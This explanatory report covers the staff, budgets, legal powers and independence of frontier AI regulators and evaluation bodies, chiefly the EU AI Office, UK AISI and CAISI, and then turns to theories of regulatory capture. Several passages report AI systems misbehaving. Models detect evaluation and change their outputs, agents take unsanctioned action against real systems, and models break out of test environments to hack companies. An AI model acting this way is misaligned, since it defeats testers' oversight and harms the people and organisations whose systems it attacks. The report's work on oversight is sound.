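# Institutional Capacity and Independence of Frontier AI Regulators

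## What do capacity and independence mean for a frontier AI regulator?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many unrelated tasks, and other firms can build their own products on it. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the French company Mistral out of the frontier group because outside estimates suggest it has not used enough computing power to train a frontier model. A few developers, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable models, and several governments have now set up public bodies to oversee them.

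A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers, usually by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations carries "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10<sup>26</sup>. South Korea also uses 10<sup>26</sup> but adds two conditions, on how advanced the model is and how severe its effects could be. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model between the two thresholds therefore falls under the EU's stricter tier but outside Korea's class.

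### The work of overseeing a developer

Much of a frontier AI regulator's work starts with reading the risk assessments and serious incident reports that developers submit. Schwab and colleagues argue that a duty to report can't be enforced in practice unless it has four elements: a body to report to, an event that triggers the duty, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting.

Evaluators test a model by measuring what it can do, attacking it to see whether its safeguards hold (red-teaming), checking whether its operators can still stop it, and comparing what a person can achieve with and without it (an uplift test). These tests have a weakness with no close parallel in testing a bridge or a drug. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), frontier models can tell when they are being evaluated, with up to 80 per cent accuracy, and adjust their outputs. If a model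 can hide a capability from its testers, a law requiring testing is necessary but won't be enough.

Incidents also need investigating, including those that happen during the tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. An agent here is a model that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps by itself.

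The last part of the work is compulsion, which means ordering a developer to change or withdraw a model and punishing breaches. In the EU this falls to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) gives the maximum fine for these providers as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

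A regulator, such as the AI Office, is a public body with legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. An evaluation body is a public body that tests models but cannot compel developers to do anything. Examples are UK AISI, which sits inside a government department, and CAISI in the US Commerce Department, which was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026.

Private organisations do some of the same work. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside both government and the developer that tests or audits models. METR, a leading example, concentrates on the risks of AI agents. Proposals for AI also include two other private arrangements. An independent verification organisation is a private auditor of AI developers, licensed or designated by a public authority. A self-regulatory organisation makes and enforces rules for an industry under public supervision, and is funded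 and partly run by that industry.

### Capacity

A body's capacity consists of its staff, expertise, money, computing power and access to information. Distinguishing these is useful because a body can have plenty of one and almost none of another.

A regulator's headcount is a poor measure of its expertise. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from British policing, describes that expertise as the ability to design an evaluation, tell a solid finding from an artefact of how the test was built, and work out what a model's behaviour means for a particular job. The paper ranks this among the scarcest skills in the field and recommends concentrating it in one institution. It concedes that once one body holds most of the experts, nobody outside is well placed to check that body's evaluations.

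A regulator needs money for staff and computing power. Running a large model through thousands of test tasks takes a lot of specialised hardware, and a regulator that cannot buy or rent enough has to run fewer tests or borrow the developer's hardware.

Funding does not directly give a regulator access to information. There is an information asymmetry because the developer knows how it trained its model, what its internal tests found, and what has recently gone wrong, while the regulator does not. An outsider learns these things if the law compels the developer to disclose them or if the developer agrees to. Third-party evaluators working by agreement report that access is inconsistent and that they get days with a model rather than weeks, according to research that Schwab and colleagues cite. A regulator also needs experts to make use of access, since without them it cannot interpret the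 documents it receives.

### Independence

A regulator can lose its independence to politicians, to the industry, or to both. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) defines independence from politicians as the degree to which an agency takes its day-to-day decisions without politicians interfering through threats or inducements, and without weighing what politicians would prefer. Regulatory capture is a loss of independence to the industry, in which the industry's own actions steer regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests.

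*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) lists indicators for judging a regulator's independence from industry, including how often people move between the regulator and the companies it oversees (the revolving door), how often the two sides meet, and whether the regulator's budget is adequate. Capacity and independence are therefore not wholly separate. The budget probably matters because an agency that can't afford to do its own analysis relies on the industry's.

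Both kinds of independence can be formal or actual. Formal independence is the protection from outside control that a body's founding rules give it. Actual independence is how far the body makes its own decisions in practice, without direction from politicians or industry.

Formal independence is easy to look up, since it consists of rules such as the length of the head's term, the grounds for dismissal, the source of the budget and whether a minister can overturn decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls AI developers, reduces the test to who can remove a member and who pays them. Even so, reputation misleads people. Guidi (2013), in *Delegation and Varieties of Capitalism*, suspects that many experts would say the German competition authority has more formal independence than the Italian one. The Italian authority has more, because its members serve seven years and nobody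 can remove them, while the German authority sits under the economics ministry and its president has no fixed term.

Actual independence is harder to observe than formal independence, and it can be higher or lower. Gilardi and Maggetti compared formal and actual independence from elected politicians at 16 Western European regulators. The Swedish competition authority scored higher in practice than on paper, while the Dutch telecoms agency had strong formal protection but little independence in practice. Across all 16, the formal score accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in the actual one.

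Sixteen is a small sample, and a larger study reached a different result. Hanretty and Koop used the tenures of 321 chief executives at 87 European agencies as a stand-in for actual independence, counting how quickly heads came and went and how often a new head arrived within six months of a new government. In Greece, for instance, the government that took office after the March 2004 election replaced the entire board of the capital-markets regulator. On this measure formal independence did matter, as did the strength of the rule of law and the number of political actors who have to agree before anyone can punish the agency. The measure is rough, because a head who stays for years may be obedient, though Hanretty and Koop checked their longest-serving cases and found little sign of that. Good founding rules probably help but don't guarantee independence in practice. Busuioc's *Accountability,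 Control and Independence*, which draws on interviews with senior practitioners, also found that some EU agencies have far less autonomy in practice than their legal rules grant.

### Small and strong, or large and weak?

People often claim that a small, well-resourced, independent body oversees AI better than a large, weak one. This claim combines four factors that can vary separately: size, resources for each task, legal power and independence.

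A regulator's size is its total staff or budget. Its resources per task are that total divided among everything it has to do. Suppose one regulator has 60 people watching five developers and another has 300 watching a hundred. The smaller regulator is better resourced, because it has twelve people per developer and the larger one has three.

The AI Office shows how much the division matters. Its staff work across six units, among them "Excellence AI and Robotics" and "AI for Societal Good", and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that only two of the six deal with enforcing the rules on agents. The Office also represents the Commission in international forums and helps coordinate a network of "AI factories", according to the OECD entry. *Regulating AI Agents* compares the Office with METR, which employs 30 people to study one subset of the risks from agents, and concludes that the Office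 looks stretched. That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison is limited because METR has no law to enforce and the Office can hire outside experts for skills it lacks. According to Schwab and colleagues, METR itself is under contract to help the Office assess the risk of humans losing control of a model.

A regulator's legal powers don't depend on its size or resources. A legislature can give a body of ten people the power to impose fines, or fund a body of several hundred that can only make requests. Independence varies separately from both capacity and legal power, and it is common for a minister to be able to dismiss the head of a powerful regulator at will.

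Scholars who score regulators often mix these features. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) puts independence and legal authority on a single scale, so there is no obvious score for a well-protected body with no powers. The index of formal independence that Gilardi and Maggetti use counts an agency's powers to make rules and impose sanctions as part of its independence. Hanretty and Koop treat the scope of an agency's powers as a separate feature, which is more useful for the size question. If each of the four features can be only high or low, there are sixteen possible kinds of body, and the slogan compares two that differ on all four. Even if the small body does better, the reason might be its independence or its power to levy fines rather than its size.

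### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

The broadest recent count of who holds legal power over general-purpose AI is in an August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues. It covers twenty "middle powers", which they define as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have influence over how people use the models. These are the European Union and nineteen others, from France, Germany and the United Kingdom to Kenya, Peru and Taiwan. The sample excludes the United States and China.

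Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators in twenty jurisdictions, accepting only primary texts. They extracted every provision on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibitions and the monitoring that supports them, and reporting serious incidents. An AI model, Claude Opus, proposed many of the codings, and a researcher checked each one against the source. When a completed search found no provision, the team recorded the absence as a finding. At least one outside expert then reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. The team collected 101 legal and policy documents and recorded 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. They picked the jurisdictions by hand, so the proportions shouldn't be generalized beyond them.

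The documents name 144 governance actors. Most are ministries and departments (53) or regulators of particular sectors such as finance (33). Nearly four in five existed before they had anything to do with AI, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators.

Five of the nine hold no enforcement powers: UK AISI, its Canadian counterpart, and the German, Indian and Australian safety institutes. By the definitions above these are evaluation bodies, which leaves four regulators at most. Governments created 31 of the 144 actors specifically for AI, and the researchers found that only four of those 31 can enforce anything: the EU AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far exists only in a bill. Of all 144 actors, 48 per cent have enforcement powers, but most of these are older institutions with other jobs.

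The paper's other main finding is that governments built the capacity to evaluate models without the authority to act on the results. The paper identifies 136 provisions on evaluation and verification. Six are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Ninety of the 136 allow or require self-assessment by whoever builds or uses the system. Eleven jurisdictions have some kind of evaluation body, but only the AI Office can act on what it finds.

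Schwab and colleagues conclude that institutes outside the EU lack authority rather than capability. Their data support the claim about authority but not the one about capability, because they coded the legal powers each body holds on paper and not its staff, budget or technical skill. They acknowledge this limit. Some of these institutes may well lack both the authority to act and the means to evaluate properly.

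A regulator can also have more influence over companies than its legal powers suggest. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as an order, although Japan has no binding law in any of the four areas. In the Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. In both cases, the authority already had power over the companies for other reasons. UK AISI has no such power over developers and tests only the models they choose to submit.

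## What can the EU, UK and US bodies do today?

Of the three bodies, only the AI Office can compel a developer to do anything, but UK AISI probably has more people who can test a model. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports a parliamentary answer in which Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, put the Office's staff at more than 140, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. UK AISI's website lists more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. CAISI is much smaller. Transformer's mid-2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its budget at about $15 million for the year and its staff at less than a third of UK AISI's.

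| | AI Office | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 140 (by June 2026, Pisonero Hernández) | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams (June 2026, AI Security Institute) | Less than a third of UK AISI's (mid-2026, Transformer) |
| Technical staff | Most of the 40 or so people in the safety unit (by June 2026) | Over 100 (June 2026) | A small group with a strong reputation (mid-2026) |
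| Yearly budget | Part of the European Commission's own budget | £66 million (June 2026) | $10 million from Congress, plus about $5 million from a loan (2026) |
| Legal powers over developers | Can demand information and access, order changes or withdrawal, and impose fines (since 2 August 2026) | None (September 2026) | None (mid-2026) |
| Place in government | Inside the Commission's department for digital policy (July 2026) | Inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (June 2026) | Inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department (mid-2026) |
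| Public output | Information requests to more than 30 companies, no fines (early December 2026) | A report on trends in frontier AI, technical papers and free testing software (June 2026) | Assessments of models, until the administration stopped their publication in June 2026 |

### The AI Office's legal powers

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the first year it instead held talks with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues". The AI Office still prefers these talks and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes those powers as a sequence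 of rising severity: requesting information, testing the model, and ordering a change. Providers that fail to comply at any of these steps can be fined.

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require it to draw up, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the provider complies. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, such as assessing and reducing that risk and reporting serious incidents. The provider must reply to each request, which has to state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

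The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds on which the Office can test a model. It may do so if the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance. It may also test without an earlier request to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can then demand access through an API (an interface that lets one program query another) or by other technical means, including access to the source code. It can also appoint outside experts to run the tests.

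*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, dated 20 July 2026, sets out how far this access may go. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), access to the machines that run it, and the ability to inspect and alter the system's state during a test. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the Commission.

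The Commission can also have the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. This is probably important, because a developer who could read the testers' queries would learn what they were looking for.

The regulation also requires the Commission, before appointing an outside expert, to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two had a contract in the previous 12 months. Such a contract counts against the expert but is not disqualifying. A ban would have been simpler, but it might have left the Commission with almost nobody to appoint. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as very thin.

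According to RGPD's *Article 93*, an unofficial copy of the legal text, the Commission can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. Article 54 makes providers from outside the EU appoint a representative there.

The Office can require a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has first given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Its legal power to give this order therefore depends on its technical capacity. Without enough staff or outside experts to test a model, it can't give the order.

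Before it orders anything, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often promise to change their behaviour to avoid a formal finding against them. He thinks it could become a powerful tool if the Office uses it early and transparently. If the dialogues produce only vague, non-binding assurances, he expects developers to conclude that the Office doesn't want confrontation.

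Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that it finds acted intentionally or negligently. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 101*, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, whether the provider broke the rules, ignored a request for information or answered it misleadingly, refused access to a model, or disobeyed an order under Article 93. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

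Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, for ignoring requests and refusing access, but the text of Article 101 does not support this. The lower figure may come from a different penalty, which a law firm's note on Mondaq says applies to companies that mislead the authorities about AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models they are built on.

To fine a provider, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings, and gives it at least 21 days to answer in writing. The provider can then go to court, since every decision the Commission takes under the Act is open to review by the EU's Court of Justice, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.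 The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the rules.

The Act gives the Office less power to carry out its own inspections. The note on Mondaq describes powers to inspect a company's premises and interview people there, but these apply to AI systems that the Office supervises, not to models as such. The gap may matter little in practice, because the Office supervises any system whose provider also built the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot.

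### How many people enforce the rules

Published figures for the Office's staff range from 36 to over 140, mostly because they measure different things. The higher figure covers the whole Office, including the units that promote AI and have no part in enforcement.

Two units do most of the enforcement of the rules on models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026), published at the end of July, reports that they have 71 people in total. One unit handles regulation and compliance. The other examines how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so it is almost certainly the "safety unit" in Virkkunen's answer.

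Virkkunen said that unit alone had over 40 people, while *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 on 28 July. If 36 is right, the compliance unit has 35 people. If Virkkunen's figure still held in July, the compliance unit has 30 or fewer. Some people may have left in between, or the two counts may differ in whether they include vacant posts. The difference is too small to change the overall assessment.

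Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts to open across the two units during 2027. AP reported on 31 July that the Office was expanding by 38 people. These are probably the same posts, in which case AP's report makes the expansion sound closer than it is. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people by the end of 2027.

More than 30 companies received information requests in August, so the current 71 officials amount to little more than two per company, and they have other duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists some outside help: a scientific panel of 60 independent members, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who advises the Office on testing models. The Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers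 and another for companies that build products on somebody else's model, which may bring in information that its own staff would not have time to find.

### The first information requests

The Office used Article 91 within a month of getting the power. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The note on Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. That rules out 29 August and fits 24 August, which was a Monday. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) places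 on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

Some of the requests concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, whether over a network or by entering the building. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler.

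The Commission also sent requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. These companies had not published a summary of their training data, which the Act requires of providers, or had ignored the Commission's informal questions about copyright.

In August, Virkkunen named no companies but said that some developers had received no safety questions because the Commission was already in close talks with them. In October, she told the German news agency dpa that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, 2026).

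The letters were headed "Simple request for information", which may have misled some readers about their legal force. According to the note on Mondaq, the Act's rules for AI systems distinguish a simple request, which a company may leave unanswered, from a request by formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, and a provider who receives a request under it must answer. Euractiv reported that the Commission could fine a company for not answering only after a second request, but neither Article 91 nor the list of offences in Article 101 contains that condition.

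### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's incidents raised further questions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, summarises a November news report on what the Commission then asked the two companies. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

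Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, dated 4 December, says the Commission approached both companies in October, probably with the questions that became public in November. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) says each company had received two requests in total and the Commission got the replies on 24 November. One request in August and another in October would fit that account, though KultureGeek is a weaker source than the others.

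According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Whether the Act applies is likely to be contested, because it exempts research and the models broke out during internal testing, before anything went on sale. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during that research.

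It is hard to identify anything developers do differently because of the AI Office. In its account of its dialogues, the Commission says they are meant to improve developers' practices, but doesn't name any that improved. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how to comply with the Act. Signing is a public commitment, and the Act is the obvious reason to make it, but signing doesn't show that a company has changed how it tests its models.

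A year of friendly contact did not work with every company. Some of those that received the August letters on copyright had ignored the Commission's informal questions. It is not yet clear whether the formal letters worked better.

The evidence on incident reports is slightly better. Commission officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the hacks before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, which may well be why the Commission heard first. But both companies went public anyway, and the early warning seems to have informed the Commission sooner without changing how the companies ran their tests.

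Four months is a short time to judge a regulator. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of that law taking effect for the largest platforms, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year. He argues that platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission started asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. He also notes that the team enforcing that law was larger and had years of experience in competition cases.

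Some campaigners want the Office to move faster. Uuk describes a November letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers asked EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to check these declarations.

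### UK AISI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal powers, so it has focused its spending on being useful to developers. It tests leading models before and after release, by agreement with the companies. Its research covers how far models can help with cyberattacks, how well safeguards hold against misuse, whether models can copy themselves or evade control, and how they might be used to influence people. It publishes much of this work, and it gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, so other testers can build on it.

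Besides its £66 million annual budget, UK AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing power, so it rarely needs to borrow a developer's hardware to run a large test. A September 2026 column in Mint calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models and mentions £240 million that the government gave it in 2025. That sum must cover several years, since it is more than three and a half times the annual budget.

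The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, well over twice as many people as the AI Office's safety unit. Several of its leaders come from the companies it now tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI, and the chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The best evidence that developers act on this work is in the model cards or system cards they usually publish with new models, which describe tests and known weaknesses. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. Both companies therefore let a government body examine a model and publicly acknowledged the faults it found.

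This effect on conduct is real but limited. The developers write the cards and decide which outside findings to include. A fault listed in a card is one that the developer has acknowledged but may not have fixed before release. The companies' own testers might also have found the same faults. The AI Security Institute describes its access as a way to support developers' "safety-related decisions", but it gives no example of a company delaying a release or redesigning a safeguard as a result.

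UK AISI also has influence through the British government. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Transformer finds that the institute feeds into the work of regulators and of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on protecting computer systems. A developer that ignored a serious finding would therefore risk a difficult conversation with people more powerful than the institute. This may be part of why companies cooperate, although commercial self-interest would also explain it, since they get expert testing for free.

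The voluntary arrangement has worked so far with the developers that matter most. Mint's column notes that UK AISI got early access to Mythos while Anthropic was still restricting the model because of its cyber capabilities. The column also argues for giving the institute real authority, on the grounds that monitoring a dangerous technology is of little use if nobody can stop it. That concern is fair, but a company may be more open with an adviser than with a body that can punish it, so UK AISI might lose some of its current access if it became a regulator.

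### CAISI

Comparisons of the British and American budgets vary because CAISI has two sources of money. Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, and it has a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, split across two years. Together these come to about $15 million for 2026.

At roughly $1.33 to the pound, UK AISI's £66 million is about $88 million. That is almost six times $15 million, the ratio Transformer gives. Mint's column compares the £66 million with the $10 million alone, which gives a ratio between eight and nine. Both ratios are correct, but the higher one is the better guide to the long term because the loan included in the $15 million runs out after two years and Congress may not replace it.

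CAISI has skilled people despite its small budget. Transformer reports that many regard its technical staff as among the best in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led alignment work at OpenAI, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The centre manages voluntary agreements under which American developers submit models for testing, and it evaluates foreign models. It had testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, but in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the web page describing them and did not explain why. The centre is also supposed to coordinate other federal agencies' work on AI risks. None of these tasks has a basis in statute, so an administration could drop them without asking Congress.

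The clearest test of CAISI's influence came in 2026, when the US government intervened in the release of frontier models. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. These are larger changes in developers' conduct than any that the AI Office or UK AISI can show it caused.

Yet Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the model went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The decisions came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and CAISI's findings appear to have had little influence. The US government could stop a release and had experts who could measure the danger, but nothing required the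 decision-makers to consider what those experts found.

This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and private advice can matter without leaving a trace. The public evidence still supports the account. The OpenAI and Anthropic cards that credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities list none found by CAISI, even though the two bodies have an agreement to share research and testing. CAISI may have found faults that the developers chose not to publish, or that it reported only inside government. Since June, when the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, outsiders have had little way to find out.

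## How does an industry come to capture its regulator?

Companies try to influence the bodies that oversee them, and some of that influence is useful. A developer knows things about its models that a regulator needs to learn, and it can often spot a rule that won't work. Economists and lawyers have explained in several ways how such influence turns into capture, and their explanations call for different remedies.

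### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of how this happens in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them and that it works mainly for their benefit. Companies want things that only a state can provide, such as subsidies or barriers against new competitors. Politicians want votes and money, which companies can help supply.

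The public tends to lose this contest because each person has little to lose. Suppose a rule costs ten million people €2 a year each and gives the €20 million to one company. The company could sensibly spend several million euros to keep the rule, but none of those people would give up an afternoon to save €2. Georgetown Law's *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* describes this as a variant of the collective action problem, in which people share an interest but fail to organise around it.

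The same logic applies to weak safety rules. A developer saves the full cost of any test it doesn't have to run, while the added risk falls on many people who may never hear of the test.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) object to Stigler's method for proving his theory of capture, which was to find out who gains and who loses from a rule and infer its real purpose from the answer. As the economist Roger Noll pointed out, every rule redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss add that regulators of a single industry have become much rarer with the rise of health, safety and environmental rules, which makes Stigler's theory harder to apply. A frontier AI regulator, however, oversees a handful of large companies in one line of business, so the theory probably fits it better than it fits an environmental agency.

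### An official who can hide a finding

Stigler's account does not explain why a legislature that dislikes capture doesn't simply stop it. One reason, according to Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991), is that the legislature cannot see what the regulator sees. In their model, an official tries to learn something about a company, such as whether its costs are low, and sometimes finds proof. The official cannot forge proof but can hide it, so a legislature that receives an empty report cannot tell whether the official found nothing or hid the proof.

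Suppose an official discovers that a new model has a dangerous capability. If the finding never comes out, the developer can release the model on time and gain 100, so it will spend up to 100 on the official's silence. Cash bribes are illegal and fairly easy to trace, so the developer offers a favour instead, perhaps a hint of a good job later. Favours are an inefficient form of payment, and one that costs the developer 100 may be worth only 40 to the official. The official will therefore report the finding only if honesty is worth more than 40, counting pay, promotion, professional pride and not having to worry about exposure.

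Let G be the company's gain from the official's silence, k the share of a favour's cost that reaches the official as a benefit, and R the value to the official of reporting. The official reports when R is greater than k × G, which is 0.4 × 100 = 40 in this example. A legislature can change any of the three terms.

It can raise R by offering a bonus or promotion worth more than 40 to officials who report. This costs money each time an official finds something, and it could also tempt officials to exaggerate. The model's assumption that nobody can forge proof rules out exaggeration, but that assumption is more reasonable for a log file than for a judgement about how dangerous an AI model is.

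It can lower G, the amount at stake. If the finding would lead to a delay that costs the developer 50 rather than a ban that costs it 100, honesty needs to be worth only 20. Laffont and Tirole concluded that a legislature worried about capture should reduce the stakes in this way, even though this makes regulation less efficient in other respects. AI developers have less reason to suppress a finding if the regulator can order a modest fix than if it can only ban the model, though milder consequences also deter less.

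Or it can lower k by making favours more costly to deliver. If officials cannot work for a developer for two years after leaving the regulator, a job offer that costs the developer 100 might be worth only 10 to an official, so honesty needs to be worth only slightly more than 10 to that official.

By the same arithmetic, it helps to let several people see the evidence. If three officials each hold a copy, the developer has to buy the silence of all three with the same 100. Each is then offered a favour worth about 13, so a much weaker attachment to honesty is enough for an official to refuse.

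These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured k for an AI regulator. Carpenter and Moss complain that Laffont and Tirole's later book on regulation doesn't test the theory either, and that its models have limited use for the kinds of capture that matter most to public policy.

### Officials who believe the industry

The calculation also assumes that officials know they are hiding something. James Kwak's chapter on the financial crisis, in the volume edited by Carpenter and Moss, describes officials who don't know, a problem he calls cultural capture. He argues that regulators more readily accept the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, who have higher status, or whom they know personally, even when those people offer no favours. Rewarding officials for reporting won't help, because an official who sincerely believes a developer's account sees nothing to report.

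Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, looked for this in interviews with AI policy experts. Status came up in seven of their 17 interviews. One expert said that politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and another said that company executives dismiss outside experts as old and out of date. No one suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak says they did with banks. But the interviews took place in early 2024, when there were hardly any regulators of advanced AI. Several leaders of UK AISI and CAISI have since come from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so experts might answer differently today.

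### Too much information

A company can also gain influence by giving a regulator more information than it can absorb. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this information capture in 2010. US agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and little limits how long or technical those comments can be. A wealthy company can submit far more material than a citizens' group can read, let alone answer, and after a while only the industry and the agency can follow the argument.

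Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this idea. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were using evidence to overwhelm agencies. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture.

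However, their method makes it hard to rule out flooding. They compared comments of equal length and removed appended reports before counting, but a company trying to swamp an agency would probably send long comments with bulky appendices. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, so some of the industry's evidence may come through them.

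The study also doesn't examine whether the comments changed anything. Earlier research it reviews is mixed. Yackee and colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final US rules. Love, who studied 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited a comment in order to reject it, apparently to protect themselves in court.

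### Proving that capture has happened

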